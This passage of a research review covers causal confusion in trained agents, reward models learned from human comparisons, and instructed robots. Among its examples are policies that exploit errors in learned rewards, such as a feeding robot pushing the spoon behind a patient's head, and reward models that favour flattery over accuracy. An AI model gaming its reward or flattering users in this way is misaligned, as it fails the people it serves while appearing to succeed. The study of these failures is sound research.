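Gupta and colleagues could measure causal confusion because they had added the misleading tile themselves. Gajcin and Dusparic's program, ReCCoVER, is designed to detect such confusion in a trained agent before deployment. In their example, a medical system learns to send people with arm pain to emergency care, since arm pain often accompanies heart attacks, and then does the same for someone with a minor arm injury. ReCCoVER would remove the arm pain from a heart attack patient's record and check whether the system still recommends urgent care.

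The program works in four steps:

1. It looks for critical states, where the agent expects more reward than in any state it could move to next. These are usually moments when the agent is about to complete part of its task.
2. In each critical state, it forces one feature at a time to a different value. It keeps only altered states that are new to the agent or nearly so. With the settings in the paper, this means states that occurred at most once in the agent's recorded experience.
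3. It runs the agent from each altered state for one to three steps, and does the same with other policies that trained on only some of the features. A single network represents all these policies by means of input masks, as in de Haan and colleagues' work.
4. It reports causal confusion if the agent fails and one of the other policies does well.

The comparison in the last step guards against false alarms. Changing a feature might make the task impossible, for instance by moving a goal out of reach, but then every policy would fail. If a policy that never had access to the feature succeeds where the agent fails, the feature is a likely cause of the failure.

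Gajcin and Dusparic tested ReCCoVER on agents they had confused on purpose. In the first task, a taxi had to pick up a passenger and take them to a destination. They added a description of the passenger that correlated with the destination, and scrambled the destination in training so that the agent would rely on the description. ReCCoVER found 16 critical states and reported confusion in 4 of them, one for each possible destination. It reported none in the states where the taxi was picking up the passenger, which was correct because the destination doesn't matter at that point.

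In one version of the traffic task, the agent had learned to copy the vehicle in front. ReCCoVER found two critical states, one at the light and one just before the goal. It reported confusion in the state at the light, where the vehicle in front drove through on red. The researchers then trained new agents that used the right features in the affected states, and ReCCoVER found no confusion in these agents.

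These tests are rather easy. Five features allow 32 subsets and six allow 64, but the researchers tried only four subsets of the five features and three of the six, all chosen in advance. A person also had to work out from the results in which parts of the task the agent should use different features. To train the corrected traffic agent, the researchers had to add the separating situations that the first agent had lacked, using a simulator in which other vehicles sometimes ran red lights.

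### Which features should a designer drop?

Designers who know that a feature is misleading can hide it from the agent. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues tested this with CausalPPO, a version of PPO that "ignores spurious features by construction". They added spurious features to three variants of CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. CausalPPO closed 99.8% to 100% of the resulting performance gap.

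A feature can't mislead a policy that can't respond to it, so a figure near 100% is unsurprising. The result shows how much designers gain if they already have the right list of features, but it is much weaker evidence that a program can find that list.

In CartPole, the experimenters know which features are spurious because they added them. Elsewhere, designers might know enough about the task to rule some out, as a driving engineer could rule out the colour of the sky. They can also intervene, as ReCCoVER does, or compare how well policies that use different features perform in environments where the correlations differ. Each of these approaches requires information from outside the original data, which on its own would have supported the yellow tile 98% of the time.

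There may also be no single list that is right throughout a task. The traffic agent has to ignore the vehicle in front when the light is red, but watch it when the light is green to avoid hitting it. Dropping the feature would prevent one kind of accident but cause another. An agent that sees only pixels has no separate input for the designers to drop.

### When the records leave out a cause

The true cause was visible in these experiments, but Kirk and Krueger's argument about shorts and ice cream concerns records that don't show it. They were thinking of language models, which first learn to predict a fixed body of text, and they doubted that more text would fix causal confusion.

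Suppose half the days in a town are sunny. A person there buys ice cream on 90% of sunny days and 10% of cloudy ones, whatever they are wearing. They wear shorts on 60% of sunny days and 20% of cloudy ones, so 75% of the days with shorts are sunny. A model that sees the clothes but not the weather learns that

P(ice cream | shorts) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

This is correct for the town. In a cloudier place, where only 25% of the days with shorts are sunny, the correct figure is 0.3. A single prediction can't be right for both places, however much data is collected from them.

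The mistake gets worse when somebody acts on the prediction. Handing out shorts would not change an ice cream seller's sales, because P(ice cream | do(shorts)) is 0.5, the same as if the seller did nothing. But the person in the first town buys ice cream only 37% of the time on days without shorts, so a seller who relied on the records would expect handing out shorts to nearly double sales. A seller who handed out shorts on randomly chosen days would soon notice that doing so had no effect on sales.

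Kirk and Krueger worry more about the same pattern in models that developers train to predict and then use to make decisions. The model's decisions canLead to situations that were rare in the training data, where the correlations it learned may no longer hold. Kirk and Krueger were least sure whether *fine-tuning*, a shorter round of training after the main one, could correct the model.

One commenter objected that people learn most of their science from books, not experiments, and that the text language models train on is full of discussion about causes. Kirk and Krueger agreed that models would learn to imitate such discussion but doubted that the models would apply it reliably. The commenter answered that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could already solve mathematical word problems unlike those it had trained on.

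This objection is strong when somebody has done the experiment and written it up. For example, a report of a drug trial describes an intervention, even if the model only reads about it. The objection is weaker for a hidden cause that nobody has recorded.

Another commenter expected spurious patterns to disappear as models grow, because the true causal structure explains the most data in the least space. A third cited research in which retraining only a network's last layer made it robust to spurious correlations. This suggests that a confused network may already contain the right features but not use them. Kirk and Krueger agreed that continued training would help with predictions in a new setting, but thought the model might learn the new setting's spurious correlations instead.

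The argument has been a poor forecast of what language models would be able to do. The doubt about mathematics is out of date, since models now do research-level work in it. Mathematics isn't much of a test of the central claim, though, because a mathematical problem normally states everything its answer depends on.

The claim has also become harder to test, because developers now follow training on prediction with reinforcement learning, in which language models act and receive rewards for the results. Kirk and Krueger had listed this among the possible fixes. It gives a model the kind of data that the ice cream seller gets from handing out shorts, but it doesn't rule out causal confusion. The search agent in *Spurious Tool Use* learned during reinforcement learning to react to a pair of empty answer tags.

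### An opponent the learner can't see

In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) created a hidden cause in Pong. They trained a learner on recordings of a skilled player that could see the whole screen, but masked the opponent and the score in the recordings. The skilled player tends to hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner and can't return it. The learner can't see where the opponent is, so centre shots look better to it than they are.

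With invented figures, suppose the opponent is in a corner 30% of the time. A centre shot then wins the point 80% of the time, but otherwise only 10%. A side shot always wins 50%. The skilled player plays to the centre when the opponent is in a corner and to the side when it isn't, so the recordings show centre shots winning 80% and side shots 50%. But a learner that can't see the opponent would win only

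0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31%

of points by always playing to the centre. More recordings of the same player would confirm the 80%.

Li and colleagues' method, Causal-DQN, assumes the worst about whatever the recordings can't show. For an action x in a state s, it calculates a value that the true one can't fall below:

P(x | s) × (recorded reward + γ × value of the next state)
+ P(other actions | s) × (lowest possible reward + γ × value of the worst next state)

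γ again discounts later rewards. The first line covers the occasions when the player chose x, for which the recordings show what happened. On the other occasions the player had some reason to choose differently, and the learner can't tell what x would have led to. If we ignore later rewards and count a lost point as 0, the centre shot gets 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and the side shot gets 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The cautious learner therefore plays to the side, which is the better choice for a player that can't see the opponent.

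The researchers tested the method on twelve Atari games with parts of the screen hidden from the learner. It consistently outperformed standard DQN when the demonstrator could see something relevant that the learner couldn't. In Pong, two versions of DQN trained on the masked recordings never learned to play well.

The drawback of this caution is that an action the demonstrator rarely took gets a low value even if it is excellent, because the worst case makes up most of the sum. The method therefore favours what the demonstrator did often, which is sensible when the demonstrator is skilled but less so when the recordings come from a poor player.

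This fault differs from an ambiguous reward. In Pong, the task is clear because the reward is for winning points both in the recordings and in the game, but the learner wrongly estimates what its own shots would achieve. If it played for itself, nothing hidden would influence its choice of shot, and its success rate with centre shots would drop to the true 31%. (Playing with half the screen covered would still be hard, and a DQN agent that learned that way in Li and colleagues' experiment also failed.) The agent in the corridor already acts for itself and learns exactly what walking right achieves, but its training doesn't establish whether the reward was for the coin or the wall.

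## Rewards learned from human comparisons

In CoinRun and the mazes, a short program could check whether the agent had touched the coin or the cheese, so the reward was correct. Nobody can write such a program to check whether an answer is helpful or a patient is being fed gently. Designers often show people two examples of behaviour instead, ask which is better, and train a network to predict the choices. This network, the *reward model*, then supplies the rewards for reinforcement learning. If the comparisons fit several tasks, the reward model may learn the wrong one before the agent starts training.

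### From choices to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the total rewards that the model gives to two recordings, the probability that a person prefers B is

P(B over A) = e^r(B) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Training adjusts the network to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. If A scores 1 and B scores 3, the formula gives an 88% chance that a person will choose B. Scores of 101 and 103 also give 88%, because only the difference matters. This ambiguity does no harm, since B is still better by the same amount.

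Human comparisons can leave it unclear which feature of an object a person prefers. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that has to pick up a box large enough for toys. In every comparison, one recording shows a large red box and the other a small blue one, and the person always chooses the large red box. A model that gives a box 2 points for being large and a model that gives it 2 points for being red both assign this choice a probability of 88%. If the robot later meets a large blue box and a small red one, the size model still gives the large box an 88% chance of being preferred, but the colour model gives it 12%. More comparisons between large red boxes and small blue ones can't show which model is right.

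### A spoon behind the patient's head

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this problem using three simulated tasks. A two-jointed arm had to reach a target, a robot had to feed a person with a spoon, and another had to scratch an itch on a person's arm. Each task had a true reward function, which the researchers used to generate the choices and to judge the final policies, but they trained the reward model only on the choices.

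The recordings came from a skilled policy that took random actions between 0% and 100% of the time, so they ranged from expert to random behaviour. The researchers compared every pair among 324 recordings, for a total of 52,326 comparisons. They then trained some policies on the learned reward and others on the true reward.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
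|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The failures came from errors in the learned reward rather than from poor reinforcement learning. In the feeding task, the policy trained on the learned reward averaged 277 under that reward, while the far better policy trained on the true reward averaged only 124 under the same learned reward.

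The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the person's mouth and then on behind the head. In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approached from the front, so the reward model had learned to use the signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth instead of the distance between them. Simplified to a single line through the head, the two rewards look like this:

| Position of the spoon | Reward based on distance | Reward based on signed difference |
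|---|---|---|
| 20 cm in front of the mouth | −20 | −20 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind the mouth | −20 | +20 |

The rewards are identical for every spoon position in front of the face. They differ when the spoon is behind the head, for example, but the recordings contained very few situations where they differ.

The reaching arm folded up and spun very fast. In the recordings, speed correlated slightly with reward, so the reward model gave it a small positive weight. That weight hardly affected the scores of the recorded movements, but the policy could spin the arm much faster than in any recording and collect a large reward. The reward model correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target, but it ranked a folded, spinning arm above both. The scratching robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch.

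### Distractors, larger networks, noise and missing inputs

Eight of the 13 numbers that described the reaching task, including the joints' speeds, had no effect on the true reward. Removing these distractors greatly improved the policy, and the more of them the researchers left in, the worse it did. The feeding robot didn't benefit, because its model misused the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. The true reward does depend on that position, so removing irrelevant inputs couldn't correct the error.

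Larger reward models didn't reliably help either. Results improved steadily with network size only on the feeding task with the most comparisons. Tien and colleagues also measured the distance between the learned and true rewards, where 0 means the two are equivalent. A larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the recorded states (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the states that the policies visited (0.707 against 0.598).

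Noisy choices had a similar effect. One simulated person chose between recordings with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula, and picked the worse one in just under 3% of comparisons. The reward model's test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect choices, but the resulting policies were much worse. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5% accuracy that had been trained on less data.

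Hiding the food from the reward model caused the clearest failure. In one version of the feeding task, policies succeeded 97.3% of the time when trained with a reward model that had all the relevant inputs, but only 4.0% of the time when the reward model couldn't observe the food. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food, so only the reward model needed this information.

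### When more comparisons helped

Tien and colleagues repeated the experiments with fewer recordings. The last three columns show how often the policies succeeded.

| Recordings | Comparisons | Reaching | Feeding | Itch scratching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 780 | 4.0% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| 120 | 7,140 | 5.3% | 43.7% | 0.3% |
| 324 | 52,326 | 10.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% |

More data helped the feeding robot considerably. But the variety of the data grew less than the number of comparisons did, because 67 times as many comparisons came from only eight times as many recordings.

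More data also corrected the reward for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. With 780 comparisons, the learned reward gave the poor policy trained on it a higher score than the good policy. With 7,140, the scores were about equal, and with 52,326, the good policy scored 816 and the poor one 191. The robot still ran badly, but by then the cause was the reinforcement learning, not the reward. HalfCheetah's true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the reward model's inputs.

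Scratching is more complicated because the tool has to touch the itch, move a certain distance from the last point of contact and press no harder than a set limit. More data, a larger network, perfect choices and the removal of distractors weren't enough. Performance improved greatly only when the researchers added an input that directly indicated whether the robot had scratched.

Tien and colleagues also tried two general remedies. The first subtracted reward when another network judged that the policy had strayed from the recorded behaviour. The policy exploited that network's errors too, and did even worse. The second collected ten new recordings from the current policy in each of 50 rounds and added comparisons that included them. The policies remained poor, which is surprising because these recordings should have included the behaviour that the reward model overrated. The researchers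 call this test preliminary and still think such methods may help.

### Why this isn't goal misgeneralization

The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal from a correct reward, so more training on levels with moved coins could correct it. In the feeding task, the learned reward is itself wrong, so further training on it would only make the robot better at moving the spoon behind the head. Tien and colleagues separate the two problems for this reason.

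The problem has a similar origin, however. The comparisons underspecified the reward, since both the distance and the signed difference fitted nearly all of them. Once the reward model had learned the signed difference, the policy was trained on a misspecified reward. As with other misspecified rewards, designers can notice the problem during training if they watch the robot's behavior as well as its score.

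### Sorting recordings into a chain

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, tried to get more information from a fixed set of recordings. In one of their grid tasks, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal square. The water ripples as the agent moves and settles when the agent stops, which in good recordings happens at the goal. Recordings with low returns made up at most 10% of the data, so few showed an agent standing still in the wrong place. Most comparisons therefore fit both "reach the goal" and "keep the water still".

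Their method, IMPEC, keeps some of the recordings in a chain, sorted from best to worst, and repeats these steps:

1. It trains a reward network that has a range of plausible values for each weight. Drawing several sets of weights from these ranges shows where the network is uncertain.
2. It estimates, for each recording outside the chain, how much knowing its rank would reduce this uncertainty, and picks the most informative one.
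3. It asks a person to compare that recording with a few in the chain, starting near the rank the network predicts. Equally good recordings share a place.
4. It works out the remaining comparisons. If the new recording is worse than the fifth in the chain, it must also be worse than the first four.

Binary search finds the right place for a new item in a ranked chain of 30 with about five human answers, which yield up to 30 comparisons for training.

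With 300 answers per method, IMPEC's policies earned an average return of 18.1 in an empty room, compared with 12.9 for randomly chosen comparisons. In a room with lava, the averages were 17.7 and 8.7. IMPEC made little difference in a task where the agent had to fetch a key, and no method did well at finding the right door. Each average came from only five training runs, and IMPEC's advantage was statistically clear in just one of the six tasks. In a larger test of 25 runs each, IMPEC failed twice and the ordinary method six times, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

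Chen and colleagues found that the ordinary method needed ten times as much data to become as consistent as IMPEC. That figure leaves out the answers IMPEC used for sorting. With those included, the ordinary method needed 1,500 answers, five times IMPEC's 300. IMPEC may also be sensitive to mistakes, since one wrong answer can put a recording in the wrong part of the chain and produce many false comparisons. The researchers kept the noise low in their tests.

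### Asking for the reason

A person who chooses the large red box could also say why. Hwang and colleagues add a short reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". A language network turns the reason into a list of numbers, ψ, and the task description into a second list, θ. The reward model turns each recording into a third, φ, and the reward is the dot product φ · θ.

The method then splits φ into a part in the direction of ψ and a remainder. Training requires the first part to explain the person's choice. In the stricter version, training also pushes the remainder to contribute the same reward to both recordings. If colour ends up in the remainder, it can't affect which recording gets the higher reward.

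In simulated tasks with a large and a small cube, the larger cube's colour stayed the same within each task during training. The researchers then swapped the colours. For picking up the larger cube, an ordinary reward model that learned from images chose correctly only 16.7% of the time. Training on four tasks without reasons raised this to 53.3%, because the larger cube was red in two tasks and blue in the other two. Adding reasons raised it to 96.0%.

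People wouldn't have to explain every choice. In a version with numerical inputs instead of images, an ordinary model was 54.0% accurate. Accuracy was 82.0% with a reason for every comparison and 78.3% with reasons for a quarter of them. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy to 91.3%, while rival methods barely improved. But a program generated the reasons in these experiments, and people's reasons may be vague or wrong.

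### Language models and the look of a good answer

Language model developers train reward models with the same formula, using written answers instead of recordings. People may choose an answer because it is accurate, but accurate answers may also tend to be longer or contain lists.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured how much reward models rely on such features by rewriting answers to make them longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. A language model then rewrote each altered answer to remove the added feature, so that both versions carried the same traces of rewriting. On average, four reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges on about 40% of the pairs, and on more than half of those that tested jargon or vagueness. The features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12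 with people's.

The training data partly explain this. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, people chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time. A reward model could use even small imbalances like these as a clue to quality.

Agreement with the user is a different case, because people may really prefer it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports that, in an analysis of human preference data, people were more likely to choose responses that matched a user's views. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured flattering answers less often than the human judges did. If people choose flattery over accuracy, their comparisons reward flattery, and collecting more varied comparisons from the same people won't fix that.

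Agreement can also be spuriously correlated with correctness. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes an experiment that added "Yes, you are right." to answers so that the phrase correlated with correctness in training. When this correlation changed, an ordinary reward model's accuracy fell to 47% in the worst case, about the same as guessing. A method that separates such features from the rest of the model's representation stayed within 0.05 of a model trained without the added phrase.

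### Training on altered answers

Altered answers can also serve as training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues took comparisons where neither answer had a given feature, added the feature to the rejected answer and trained the reward models further on the new pairs. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery.

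The researchers attribute the increases to overcorrection, since the models hadn't already favoured lists or flattery more than people did. This is likely because the feature appears only in the rejected answers of the new pairs, so the model learns that it is bad rather than irrelevant.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, avoid this with a method called Crome, which doesn't require a list of spurious features. A language model first names the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy, and rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. These pairs teach the reward model to respond to quality. Crome then takes pairs of answers and attaches them to an unrelated question, with the label "tie". Neither answer is now any use, but both keep their length and format, so the reward model has to learn that these don't earn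 reward by themselves. For a difference in score of Δ, the penalty on a tie is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)], where σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−Δ)

which is smallest when Δ = 0.

On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, Crome raised one model's accuracy from 81.2% to 87.8%. Accuracy rose from 77.5% to 87.1% on safety, from 63.6% to 72.3% on harder chat questions and from 85.9% to 94.4% on reasoning, but fell from 97.9% to 97.5% on ordinary chat. With some other underlying models, Crome did worse on the harder chat questions than an earlier method that also used altered data. Rewording the test or adding irrelevant text still lowered Crome's accuracy by 19.8%, compared with 21.5% for the earlier method.

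Srivastava and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of 32 answers. GPT-4 judged Crome's pick better in 44.8% of cases and the ordinary reward model's pick better in 21.9%, and the rest were ties. This evidence is weaker than the benchmark results because language models that judge answers have their own biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that such judges chose flattering answers about 75% to 85% of the time, while people did so about half the time.

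A feature can also be irrelevant to one question and relevant to another. A person's sex may affect the right medical advice but shouldn't affect help with a cover letter. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender and labelled each pair by whether the difference matters. They found that a leading reward model gave the same response a higher score when the prompt described the person as white or male, so comparing the raw scores of answers to the two prompts would mix this bias with real differences in quality. To avoid this, their method swaps the demographic words in one answer and scores both answers under the same prompt. Training the language model to close the remaining gap in scores reduced the differences between groups without lowering overall quality, and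 the model still adapted its answers where race or gender was relevant.

### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Retraining isn't the only option. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, edit the signals inside a finished reward model. To find the direction that represents length, they subtract the average internal signal for concise answers from the average for wordy ones. If p is that direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the signal for a new answer, they replace h with

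h − (p · h) p

which removes the part of the signal that lies along p. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes a related method that finds individual neurons associated with five spurious features and sets them to their median values.

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, including the leader on an updated version of RewardBench. An older model favoured wordy answers. Several newer ones, trained on data meant to remove that preference, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. All five also favoured a confident wrong answer over the same answer expressed with doubt. Removing the relevant direction reduced the biases about length and doubt without a significant loss of overall accuracy. It didn't work for flattery, which doesn't seem to correspond to any single direction.

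Correcting for one feature can also shift the problem to another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a reward that subtracted points for length. As the penalty increased, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words), as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels. A plausible reason is that expressions of doubt make answers longer and reward models tend to score them poorly, so dropping them both reduced the penalty and raised the reward model's score.

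A test on a fixed set of answers wouldn't have revealed this. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on such a set can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or lowers quality, even if the test includes the true reward of every answer. Whether a correction succeeds depends on which answers the language model produces after training on the corrected reward. The reward models for Tien and colleagues' robots had the same problem. They predicted new comparisons well and failed only when used to train a policy.

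Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend training a policy on the corrected reward, or using that reward to pick the best of many answers, and then measuring length, confidence and flattery along with correctness. They reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning and found none that reported enough to show the bias was gone. When they retested Fein and colleagues' method in this way, it improved the chosen answers for four of the five reward models and made them worse for the fifth.

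## Stating the task in words: instructed robots and language models

If rewards and comparisons leave the task ambiguous, designers could describe it to the agent in ordinary language, as the University of Amsterdam thesis proposes. The thesis's code, listed on the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, uses BabyAI, a simulated grid world where each task comes with a short English instruction. Two demonstration videos are labelled "turn on the light bulb" and "go to the key". The listing gives no experimental results, so it doesn't show whether instructed agents were less likely to learn a proxy task.

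In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn et al. studied a simple environment in which designers could specify only some of the goals through an explicit input. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, often for no apparent reason. Dorn et al. suggest that subtle features of the environment determined which goal an agent pursued, as if those features were also instructions.

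### When the scene gives the task away

An instruction helps only if the agent uses it. Suppose a robot trains in ten kitchens and always hears the same sentence in each, such as "pick up the soup" in the first and "pick up the butter" in the second. "Do what the sentence asks" and "do this kitchen's usual job" then require the same movements in every training episode. In terms of conditional entropy,

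H(instruction | scene) = 0

so the sentence tells the robot nothing that it can't work out from the picture. If the robot heard both sentences equally often in the same kitchen, the entropy there would be 1 bit, and only the sentence could supply it.

Instructed robots now usually run on *vision-language-action models*, networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Most of them learn by imitation, so the ambiguity lies in the demonstrations rather than in a reward. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such models on altered versions of LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks for a robot arm. Moving the camera lowered the success rate by about 62 percentage points on average, while rewording the instructions lowered it by 25. One of the better models, OpenVLA-OFT, still succeeded 81.5% of the time with reworded instructions, compared with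 97.1% on the original tasks.

RIPT-VLA, a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained further with reinforcement learning, scored about the same with reworded instructions, at 80.1%. If the scene already shows which task to do, rewarding a robot for completing the task gives it no extra reason to use the instruction.

The models might have coped with rewording because they understood language well, because they picked out a few keywords, or because they ignored the instruction. To find out which, Fei and colleagues first left the instruction blank. OpenVLA-OFT still did almost as well on the Object task suite, where the robot has to put a particular grocery item in a basket. By contrast, blacking out all the camera images reduced success to nearly zero in the models tested that way.

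They then asked for a different item in the same scene, and success fell almost to zero. When told to put butter in the basket instead of the usual alphabet soup, the robot put the soup in. In a scene where the usual item was butter, it took the butter when asked for tomato sauce. The robots could evidently pick up butter, so a lack of skill probably doesn't explain the failures.

Changing the instruction while keeping the scene the same is a causal intervention, and it hardly affected what the robots did. They competently did the wrong task, which fits the usual description of goal misgeneralization, although Fei and colleagues describe the models as "visual pattern matchers".

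*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) shows how much this depends on the tasks. It tested a version of π0, a widely used robot model, with an added steering method, and replaced every instruction in the LIBERO robot benchmark with a generic command such as "do something".

| LIBERO suite | Success with a generic command |
|---|---|
| Object | 96.2% |
| Spatial | 79.0% |
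| Long | 69.4% |
| Goal | 5.4% |

The ten tasks in the Goal suite use the same objects in the same layout, so a robot can't tell from the scene which task to do, and a guess would be right about one time in ten. In the other suites, the robot can usually infer the task from the scene. The model therefore seems to depend on the instruction mainly where training made it necessary. Fei and colleagues report a somewhat different pattern for OpenVLA-OFT, whose performance dropped significantly only on the Long suite when the instruction was blank. It is hard to see how a robot could do well on the Goal suite without knowing which task to do.

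Newer models score higher on the reworded instructions in LIBERO-Plus. In October 2026, *RoboSeed* (2026) reported a success rate of 83.86% and *ΔWAM* (2026) reported 91.2%. However, a reworded instruction still asks for the scene's usual task, so a robot that ignored the instructions could do well on this test. A better test is to change which object the instruction asks for. *RoboSeed* also states that its results don't demonstrate an understanding of all language variations.

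Training on reworded instructions has the same limitation. Fei and colleagues' training set includes up to 4,000 demonstrations with new wordings. These can teach a robot that two sentences mean the same thing, but they don't teach it to do different things in the same scene.

### Following the camera

The spurious feature can also be the camera's position. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, fine-tuned π0 on two sets of demonstrations with a real robot arm. One set paired viewpoint A with an instruction about one object, and the other paired viewpoint B with an instruction about another. When the robot was given the second instruction with the camera at viewpoint A, it carried out the first.

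They found a similar failure in three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recorded robot episodes. When told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator, all three consistently went to pick up a Coke instead. The collection combines many smaller datasets, and the spoon and Coke tasks came from different ones. Each dataset has its own rooms, camera positions and tasks, so a policy can use the look of a scene to narrow down what to do.

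Xing and colleagues calculate how strong this correlation is for two equally large datasets that have no objects or viewpoints in common. They assume that objects and viewpoints are independent within each dataset. On a scale from 0 (the viewpoint tells nothing about the object) to 1 (each determines the other), the correlation is

4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the entropies of the objects and viewpoints in both datasets. With one object and one viewpoint in each, C is 0 and the correlation is 1. With four of each, all equally common, C is 8 and the correlation falls to 1/3. But it never reaches zero, because the viewpoint still reveals which dataset the object belongs to. Removing that clue requires the datasets to overlap.

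The researchers therefore added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints. Separately, they used an image-generating network to show each original demonstration from the other viewpoint. The table shows results for combinations of viewpoint and instruction that were missing from the original demonstrations. The middle column measures how strongly the robot tended to do the task that usually went with the viewpoint.

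| Training data | Reliance on viewpoint | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original two sets | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object | 0 | 75% |
| With generated viewpoints | 0.15 | 55% |

Adding the third object worked even though it left some ambiguity. The first object still appeared only from viewpoint A and the second only from viewpoint B, so a robot could have matched all the demonstrations by fetching the third object when asked for it and otherwise doing the viewpoint's usual task. But from each viewpoint it now had to use the instruction to choose between two objects, and it also used the instruction in new combinations of viewpoint and object. As with the CoinRun agents trained on coins in the last fifth of the level, inductive bias favoured the intended task once the simplest proxy no longer worked.

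More variety can also make matters worse. In a simulated version of the experiment, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint. A small model called MiniVLA then failed every time on new combinations of task and viewpoint, because each viewpoint in training identified a single task. Variety is useful when the training data show each task from several viewpoints and use each viewpoint for several tasks.

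In other simulations, as the data improved, the models stopped doing the task usually paired with the viewpoint before they learned to do the requested one. Success rates alone would not have shown this early progress. The experiments were small, though, and they don't show which correlations most affect a policy trained on all of Open X-Embodiment.

### Strengthening the effect of the instruction

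Another approach changes how the model uses the instruction and leaves the demonstrations as they are. In *CofactVLA*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that images contain so much more data than short instructions that models come to rely on prominent objects or familiar layouts. They call this "causal confusion", and their remedy starts from the counterfactual question of what the robot would do in the same scene without an instruction.

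The model computes its movement twice, once with the instruction (v) and once without it (u). Zhang and colleagues then find the part of v that is at right angles to u and add a multiple of it:

new movement = v + γ (v − the part of v that lies along u)

Suppose a prominent can is straight ahead and the requested cup is to the left. Without an instruction, the robot would move 4 units forward. With the instruction, it moves 3 forward and 1 to the left. The part at right angles is the 1 unit to the left, so with γ = 2, the setting in the paper, the new movement is 3 forward and 3 to the left. (The real calculation applies to the steps by which the model generates a whole sequence of movements.)

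This calculation can only amplify an effect that the instruction already has. If the robot ignores the instruction completely, v and u are the same, the part at right angles is zero, and nothing changes. The method's second step suppresses patterns in the network's internal signals that are stronger without the instruction than with it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that neither step can supply a concept the underlying model hasn't learned.

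They compared their method with π0.5, the model it builds on, in four tasks on a real robot arm. In familiar settings, average success rose from 71.0% to 90.8%. The largest gain was in putting a red cube on a yellow plate among distracting objects, where success rose from 31% to 88%. In unfamiliar settings, average success rose from 23.5% to 75.8%.

The gain in unfamiliar settings is large, but it isn't clear that the robot had been ignoring its instructions. In one example, π0.5 succeeded on the usual background and failed on a checkered one. It may have relied on the background, or it may have been incompetent at locating objects against the new pattern. Asking for a different object in the same scene, as Fei and colleagues did, would have tested more directly whether the robot followed its instructions.

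The results on LIBERO-Plus are also mixed. The new method succeeded in 69.1% of all the altered tasks, compared with 53.6% for π0, but the comparison doesn't include π0.5. On reworded instructions, it scored 71.8%, while a version of OpenVLA-OFT scored 81.0%.

Guo and colleagues' review of causal confusion cites all three studies as examples of robots that follow the viewpoint, models that are insensitive to language, and images that override instructions. Only Zhang and colleagues use the term "causal confusion" for their own results. Xing and colleagues call the problem "shortcut learning", meaning reliance on features that are irrelevant to the task. The term fits their experiment, because the robot did what the viewpoint suggested when the viewpoint and the instruction disagreed. It also fits Fei and colleagues' swapped groceries, where the scene is the spurious feature.

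### Words learned elsewhere

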